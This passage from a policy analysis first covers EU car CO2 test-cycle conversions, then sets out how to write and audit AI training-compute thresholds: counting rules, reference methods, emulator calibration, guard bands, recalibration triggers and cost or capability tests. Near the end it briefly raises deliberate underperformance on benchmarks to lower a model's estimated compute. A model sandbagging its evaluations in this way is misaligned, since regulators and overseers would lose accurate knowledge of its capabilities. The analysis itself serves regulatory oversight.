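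The 110.1 g/km figure implies an average ratio of 1.16. The 2018 declared values gave a ratio of 1.21, which would have put the starting point at 115 g/km and the 2025 target at about 98 g/km. The stricter rules probably explain part of the difference, but the mix of cars also changed between 2018 and 2020, and the 2018 average left out plug-in hybrids and some other types.

The targets for 2021 to 2024 still used declared values. Dornoff and colleagues say legislators could not correct this because the rules were already law, and recommend lowering the target of any manufacturer that had deliberately inflated its ratio, since it could otherwise keep the benefit for four years.

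The ratio for 2025 onwards also still divides by the declared NEDC value, so a value 4 percent too low makes the target about 4 percent too high. Using declared values can be defended because manufacturers had met the old targets with them. A conversion based on measured NEDC values would have made the new targets stricter than the old ones. There was no similar history of lenient declarations to preserve under the WLTP.

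Inflated declarations can also make the new test look more realistic than it is. Using fuel records from drivers, Dornoff and colleagues found that 2018 cars approved under WLTP emitted about 14 percent more on the road than their official values, compared with around 40 percent for cars approved under NEDC. If the official WLTP values were 4.5 percent above the measured ones, road emissions were about 19 percent above the measured values. That is still a large improvement on 40 percent, but the estimate comes from only 526 cars. Fuel meters in the cars can provide a check independent of both test cycles, and the law requires the Commission to assess in 2027 whether it could use real-world data to adjust each manufacturer's average from 2030.

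## Writing a compute threshold that survives a change of method

Developers can rarely afford to repeat a large training run, so rule-makers need to set the measurement rules for a compute threshold before training starts. These rules have to cover what to count, which method is authoritative, how another method can qualify as a substitute, how to treat results near the threshold, when to recalibrate, and who may change the method. The examples here use the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the same steps work at 10^26.

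### What to count

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting all the compute a developer uses on the way to the final system, including preparing data, running branches that it later discards, and training a larger model for the final one to learn from. The distilled student in the earlier example took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP under the European Commission's rules. Adding the larger model's training raises the total to about 4.2 × 10^25, well over the threshold. According to Casper and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines also counted the larger model's training, but the final version leaves it out.

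Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, offer two other ways to deal with distillation. A regulator could cover every student whose parent is over the threshold, even if the developer never releases the parent, or it could lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models. The tenfold figure rests partly on how much smaller some students are than their parents. But they also present a comparison at equal performance, in which the best distilled models saved 60 percent of the compute, a factor of only 2.5. Counting the parent's compute whenever the developer or a partner trained it seems better, because it needs no conversion factor. This rule leaves out parents trained by anyone else, because the developer usually can't find out how much compute they took.

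Casper and colleagues would not count the compute behind resources that anyone can download for free. A developer could exploit this by publishing a half-trained model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, training it with another 3 × 10^24 and reporting only the second figure. They therefore suggest counting the compute behind anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example in the previous six months. A developer could still wait seven months, but the delay would be a serious disadvantage in a field that moves this fast.

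Whether to count safety work is more contentious. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to skimp on them. Erben and colleagues advise against judging a technique by its purpose, because safety training can also make a model more capable. The amounts of compute are usually so small that it is simpler to count all of it. For example, Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1 percent of pre-training.

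A model can use far more compute to produce its own training material than to train on it. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search behind each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and the training on that move about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the training would capture about 0.2 percent of the total. Erben and colleagues would count any computation that updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. A regulator can apply that test to future methods, which a list of named techniques can't cover.

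Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They took this from a scaling law in which loss falls with compute raised to the power −0.15. The smallest drop in loss they considered reliably detectable was 2 percent, and it takes

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

times the compute, or 14.4 percent more. But loss is a poor guide to what reasoning training adds, and a 15 percent exemption would leave out extra training like o1's entirely. Fine-tuning should count from the first operation.

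They would also add some of the compute a model uses after release. By their estimate, spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can substitute for about a 100-fold increase in training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could count as 10^26. But users often choose how long a model works on an answer, and a developer can't know their choices before training. The total would also change from a count to an estimate of performance, with the drawbacks of effective compute. A separate rule for heavy use after release would avoid changing what the threshold measures.

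Finally, the rule has to limit how much compute a developer may leave out. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20 percent. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be almost 9.5 × 10^24 under the 5 percent allowance and 1.1 × 10^25 under the 20 percent one. The 20 percent allowance is harmless for a model far from the threshold but too loose for one close to it.

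### One reference method

Erben and colleagues want developers to report two estimates, one from the model's design and one from chip time, and regulators to use an average of the two. The main text of their study uses a geometric mean, but the annex uses a harmonic mean. Suppose the two estimates are 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, just under it. With either mean, a developer could also lower the result by understating one estimate. Choosing a single reference method avoids both problems, and the other estimate can still serve as a check.

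The counting rules largely determine which method to choose. Chip time covers everything the chips did, so it suits a rule that counts nearly everything, like Casper and colleagues'. It can't separate excluded activities from included ones run on the same chips. For this reason Erben and colleagues, who prefer chip time, advise against excluding particular techniques. The Commission excludes particular activities, so its rules need a count based on design.

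For such a count, the developer could use a profiler to find the operations per token in each stage of training, then multiply by the number of tokens in the training logs. Generating answers counts as a separate stage. The developer counts operations as the Commission's guidelines specify. The profiler has to include attention, which the short formula omits. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues report that a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent more than the short formula. An omission of that size would put a model with a true total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP below a 10^25 threshold.

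Once the rule names this method, a model is legally over the threshold if its reference count exceeds 10^25. Chip time, energy and benchmark scores can still give reason to doubt the count, but it stands until someone finds a mistake in it.

### How an outsider could check the total

Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP and its cloud provider's records show 8,192 H100 chips running for 60 days. At full speed those chips would have performed 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the reported total implies a utilisation of 19 percent, just below the usual range of 20 to 60 percent. At 40 percent, the same chip time would give 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

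Electricity use can confirm the hours. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, and the data centre recorded 16.5 million kilowatt-hours, the chips ran for 11.8 million hours in all, which matches 8,192 chips running for 60 days. Electricity use gives only a weak indication of how much arithmetic the chips did.

The auditor then turns to the training logs, which show a model with 100 billion parameters and 13.3 trillion tokens. The design formula gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP, as the developer reported, but this doesn't explain the low utilisation. The chips may have stood idle, trained another model, or generated answers for reinforcement learning that the developer did not report. The cluster's job records should show which, so the auditor needs those as well as the logs for the declared run.

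| Check | What it can reveal | How mature it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing the developer's own estimates | Mistakes and clumsy under-reporting | Usable now |
| Converting energy use into chip hours | Missing chip hours | Usable now, but rough |
| Cloud companies' records | Missing chip hours and, roughly, the type of work | Technically feasible, with unclear legal authority |
| A register of large clusters | Companies able to train a model above the line | Feasible in part from public information |
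| Activity logs written by the chips | Most kinds of under-reporting | Still a proposal |

This ranking follows Erben and colleagues' 2025 assessment of the options. Public regulators don't seem to have made much progress since, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical checks in the jurisdictions it compared in 2026. A regulator can now make calculations from documents that developers supply, but it will struggle to catch a developer that falsifies all of them consistently.

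Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. That is far too lenient near the threshold. They expect honest estimates to agree within a factor of two, so any larger gap there deserves questions.

Cloud records would help more, since they don't come from the developer. But about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and a developer can split its work among several cloud companies or use its own data centres. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for records to prove compliance.

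A register of clusters would help regulators find undeclared training runs if it covered small enough clusters. President Biden's order required reports on clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of 50,000 H100 chips falls below that threshold, with about half the speed, yet at 40 percent utilisation it would reach 10^25 FLOP in six days.

### Testing a substitute on the newest models

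A regulator will sometimes need a substitute for the reference method, for example when a developer outside its reach discloses nothing. Before relying on an emulator, the regulator should compare the emulator's estimates with reference counts for the same AI models, much as power plants run a model alongside an instrument.

The regulator should fit the emulator only to models released before a certain date and test it on models released afterwards. Testing it on a randomly withheld tenth of the calibration set would overstate its accuracy, because in practice it has to produce estimates for models newer than any in the set. The test models should also be near the threshold, because an emulator can be accurate at 10^23 FLOP and inaccurate at 10^25.

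The figures below are invented. They show compute for ten held-out models in order of release. The unit is 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold of 10^25 FLOP appears as 10. The error is the log10 of the estimate minus the log10 of the reference count.

| Model | Reference count | Emulator's estimate | Error in log10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.6 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 16.8 | +0.08 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 8.0 | −0.05 |
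| 4 | 5.0 | 7.7 | +0.19 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 7.2 | −0.22 |
| 6 | 20.0 | 20.9 | +0.02 |
| 7 | 7.0 | 9.9 | +0.15 |
| 8 | 16.0 | 13.0 | −0.09 |
| 9 | 8.0 | 13.9 | +0.24 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 13.8 | +0.10 |

The average error, or bias, is +0.03, so the emulator overestimates by about 7 percent. The standard deviation is 0.15, equal to a factor of 1.4. If the regulator had set pass marks of 0.05 for bias and 0.15 for standard deviation, the emulator would pass.

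With ten models, the 95 percent interval for the bias runs from about −0.08 to +0.14, so an emulator with a true bias of 0.1 could easily pass the test. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 35 models. That many may be hard to find, since Erben and colleagues had only 23 models with enough published detail to compare the design and chip-time methods. Regulators could enlarge the set by requiring developers to supply reference counts confidentially.

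The errors may also be drifting upward. They average −0.02 for the first five models and +0.08 for the last five. Chance could produce a gap that large, but improving efficiency would also push the errors upward, so the regulator should repeat the test when it has five more models.

A standard deviation of 0.15 is optimistic for an emulator based on benchmark scores, since Epoch AI's best grade implies 0.29. It is more plausible for a substitute based on a developer's records. For the 23 models, the design and chip-time estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is also 0.15 in log10.

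### A guard band below the line

If the regulator relies on this emulator and acts only when an estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, it has about a 50 percent chance of missing a model that actually used 10^25. It would miss the fifth model in the table, for example, which used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but has an emulator estimate of 7.2 × 10^24.

A guard band lowers the level at which the regulator acts. If the regulator will tolerate a 5 percent chance of missing a model exactly at the line, it needs a margin of 1.645 standard deviations, because a normally distributed error falls further below zero than that in 5 percent of cases. The margin is

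1.645 × 0.15 = 0.247,

and the action level is

10^(25 − 0.247) ≈ 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

This assumes that the regulator has corrected any bias and knows the standard deviation exactly. If the figure of 0.15 comes from only ten models, allowing for the extra uncertainty lowers the action level to about 5.1 × 10^24.

At 5.7 × 10^24, the regulator would catch all five invented models that are over the line and four of the five that are under it. The test set is deliberately crowded around the line, so that second proportion is a poor guide to how many models under the line would be caught in practice.

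Kumar and Manning's forecasts allow a better estimate. The differences between their median figures imply about 15 new models a year between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and their method spreads models roughly evenly over each tenfold range. If models just below 10^25 are equally common, about 15 a year fall in each unit of log10. The expected numbers are then:

| Standard deviation in log10 | Action level (FLOP) | Missed per year without a guard band | Missed per year with it | Wrongly caught per year with it |
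| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 8.3 × 10^24 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| 0.15 | 5.7 × 10^24 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 3.7 |
| 0.30 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 7.5 |
| 0.61 | 9.9 × 10^23 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 15 |

With a standard deviation of 0.15, the guard band cuts the number of missed models from almost one a year to one in about 20 years. It also raises the number of models wrongly caught from 0.9 to nearly four a year, or about three extra false alarms for every miss it prevents. For comparison, the same forecasts imply 32 new models above the line in 2026.

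The estimate of four wrongly caught models a year is probably too low. Kumar and Manning made their forecasts in April 2025 and used a database of notable models, which is more likely to omit smaller ones. If twice as many models fall near the threshold, twice as many will be wrongly caught.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. Requiring a model in the guard band to meet every duty would amount to lowering the threshold to 5.7 × 10^24. The regulator should instead ask the developer for a reference count and take no further action if that count is below 10^25. The same proportional margin above the threshold gives 1.8 × 10^25. If an estimate exceeds that level, the regulator could presume that the duties apply until the developer shows otherwise, since a model below the threshold would have at most a 5 percent chance of such an estimate.

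The regulator should state the margin separately from the estimate, unlike the American panel that built its caution into its estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields.

### When to recalibrate

An emulator that passes this year may fail next year. Casper and colleagues suggest revising accounting standards every three or six months. A calendar will miss sudden changes, so the rule should also list events that require a new test:

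- a kind of chip or number format that the calibration set doesn't include
- a training method that takes up a much larger share of compute than before
- design and chip-time estimates that differ by more than a factor of two
- an average error above 0.1 in log10 for the five newest models with reference counts
- an estimate beyond the range of the models used in the last test

Small shifts matter because they use up the guard band. If a substitute starts to underestimate compute by 0.1 in log10, or about 21 percent, because it omits part of a growing reinforcement learning stage, the chance of missing a model exactly at the threshold rises from 5 to 16 percent. With an underestimate of 0.15, the chance is 26 percent. An emulator based on benchmark scores usually starts to overestimate compute as efficiency improves, which causes more false alarms.

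### Who may change the method

Changing the method of calculating compute can effectively raise or lower the threshold without anyone voting on it. When the Commerce Department adopted a new formula for computers in 2006, the limit for one type of server rose about 24-fold. Setting the threshold is a political decision about which developers should have extra duties, while choosing the method is mostly a technical one. The rule should assign the two decisions to different bodies, or at least require a different procedure for each.

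Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent expert body that follows the field continuously, because committees that meet occasionally don't build the necessary skill. Such a body could be free to change the method if it first applied the old and new methods to the same models, as the EU did with cars, and published the average ratio between the results. If the ratio was within 5 percent of 1, the new method could take effect. Otherwise, whoever sets the threshold would have to restate the number or openly accept a stricter or looser limit.

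The European Commission can now do both jobs, while California's law doesn't assign the counting method to anyone.

### A line tied to the largest model

Some of these problems come from keeping the threshold fixed. A rule-maker could instead define it relative to the frontier. In Kumar and Manning's version, a regulator would look up the largest existing model at the start of each quarter and cover any new model with at least a tenth of its compute. The table gives their median forecasts. The figures for fixed thresholds are the differences between their year-end totals.

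| Year | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

The last column would suit a regulator with a fixed staff. Erben and colleagues, who want to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26. Under these forecasts, that threshold would have covered about the right number of models in 2026 and too many by 2027.

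But the projected number of models within a factor of ten of the largest stays steady partly because Kumar and Manning assume that each tenfold range of compute, measured relative to the largest model, keeps roughly the same share of models. Their 90 percent interval for 2026 runs from 6 to 29. The historical count was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

Tying the threshold to one model also makes every developer's duties depend on the measurement of that model's compute. The largest known training run in September 2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25. If Grok 4 actually used half as much compute, the threshold should have been 2.5 × 10^25, and every model in between would have been wrongly exempted. Erben and colleagues add that leading companies could time their disclosures to move the threshold, and that smaller developers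 would find it hard to plan. They suggest using the overall growth trend instead of the largest run, which would reduce the effect of errors and manipulation.

A threshold set relative to the frontier also stops covering models as the frontier advances, however dangerous they are, so it won't work in a law meant to cover models above a fixed level of ability.

### Adding money or capability tests

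A legislature can join compute and spending thresholds with "and" or with "or", which have opposite effects. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that computation gets about 1.35 times cheaper each year, so three years later the same money would buy 3.5 × 10^26. Training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would then cost less than $100 million, so the law would no longer cover such a model, even though neither threshold had changed.

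Casper and colleagues want the compute and cost thresholds joined by "or", so that crossing either one is enough. A developer can trade one quantity for the other, for example by paying people to write text, which is expensive but takes no compute, instead of generating it by machine, which is cheap but takes a lot. When either threshold is enough, lowering one figure by raising the other doesn't help. Spending is also easier to audit than compute when a developer buys services from a company that won't disclose the compute behind them. But Erben and colleagues point out that there are no standard rules for calculating training costs either, including whether to count salaries and failed experiments. Cost therefore works better as a backstop than as the main test.

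A revenue test like the one in SB 53 can spare small developers, but it can't correct an error in a model's compute.

Capability tests measure something closer to the danger than compute does. An early draft of SB 1047 covered models that could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. That rule would have kept up with better algorithms, but it would also have made developers forecast their results before training and then argue about which benchmarks were common.

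Besides deliberate underperformance, Erben and colleagues warn that scores change with the wording of a prompt and that evaluators may test a different version of the model from the one customers use. A broad set of benchmarks reduces the influence of any single test, but it doesn't reduce the incentive to do badly on all of them. Capability tests are more useful for deciding how strict the duties attached to a model should be, once the compute filter has selected it.

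### Objections about certainty, secrecy and gaming

Developers can object that a guard band and a changeable method leave them unsure of their position. Erben and colleagues describe a provider that plans its training around one definition of compute, only for regulators to change the definition before the model is released. A rule can prevent this by applying the method in force when training begins. Erben and colleagues put a typical training run at two to six months, so the old method would rarely stay in use for long, provided that any later training of the same model uses the new one. The guard band also creates less uncertainty than it seems to, because 5.7 × 10^24 is a published number and the only duty it triggers is to produce a count.

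Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a reference count needs the number of parameters and tokens, which developers guard closely. Casper and colleagues want an itemised report on every activity, with reasons for each estimate and exemption, but they concede that sharing such reports creates a security risk. A regulator could reduce that risk by collecting only the total for each stage and sending inspectors to read the logs on the developer's premises. The developer could also deposit a digital fingerprint of the logs when training ends, as approval authorities did with car test summaries. The fingerprint would expose any later change to the logs without revealing anything about the model. The remaining risk is a reason to demand full detail only from developers inside or above the guard band.

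Developers can game a compute threshold in several ways, which need different remedies. Companies might divide a training run between them so that no company's share exceeds the threshold. Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, which covers deliberate splitting but not two unconnected developers who train the same open model in turn. A developer might also relabel training as research, and requiring an itemised report at least makes it put that claim in writing. Or it might lower its benchmark scores to bring down an emulator's estimate. A low emulator estimate should therefore never be enough by itself to clear a model, although a high one can justify asking for the logs.
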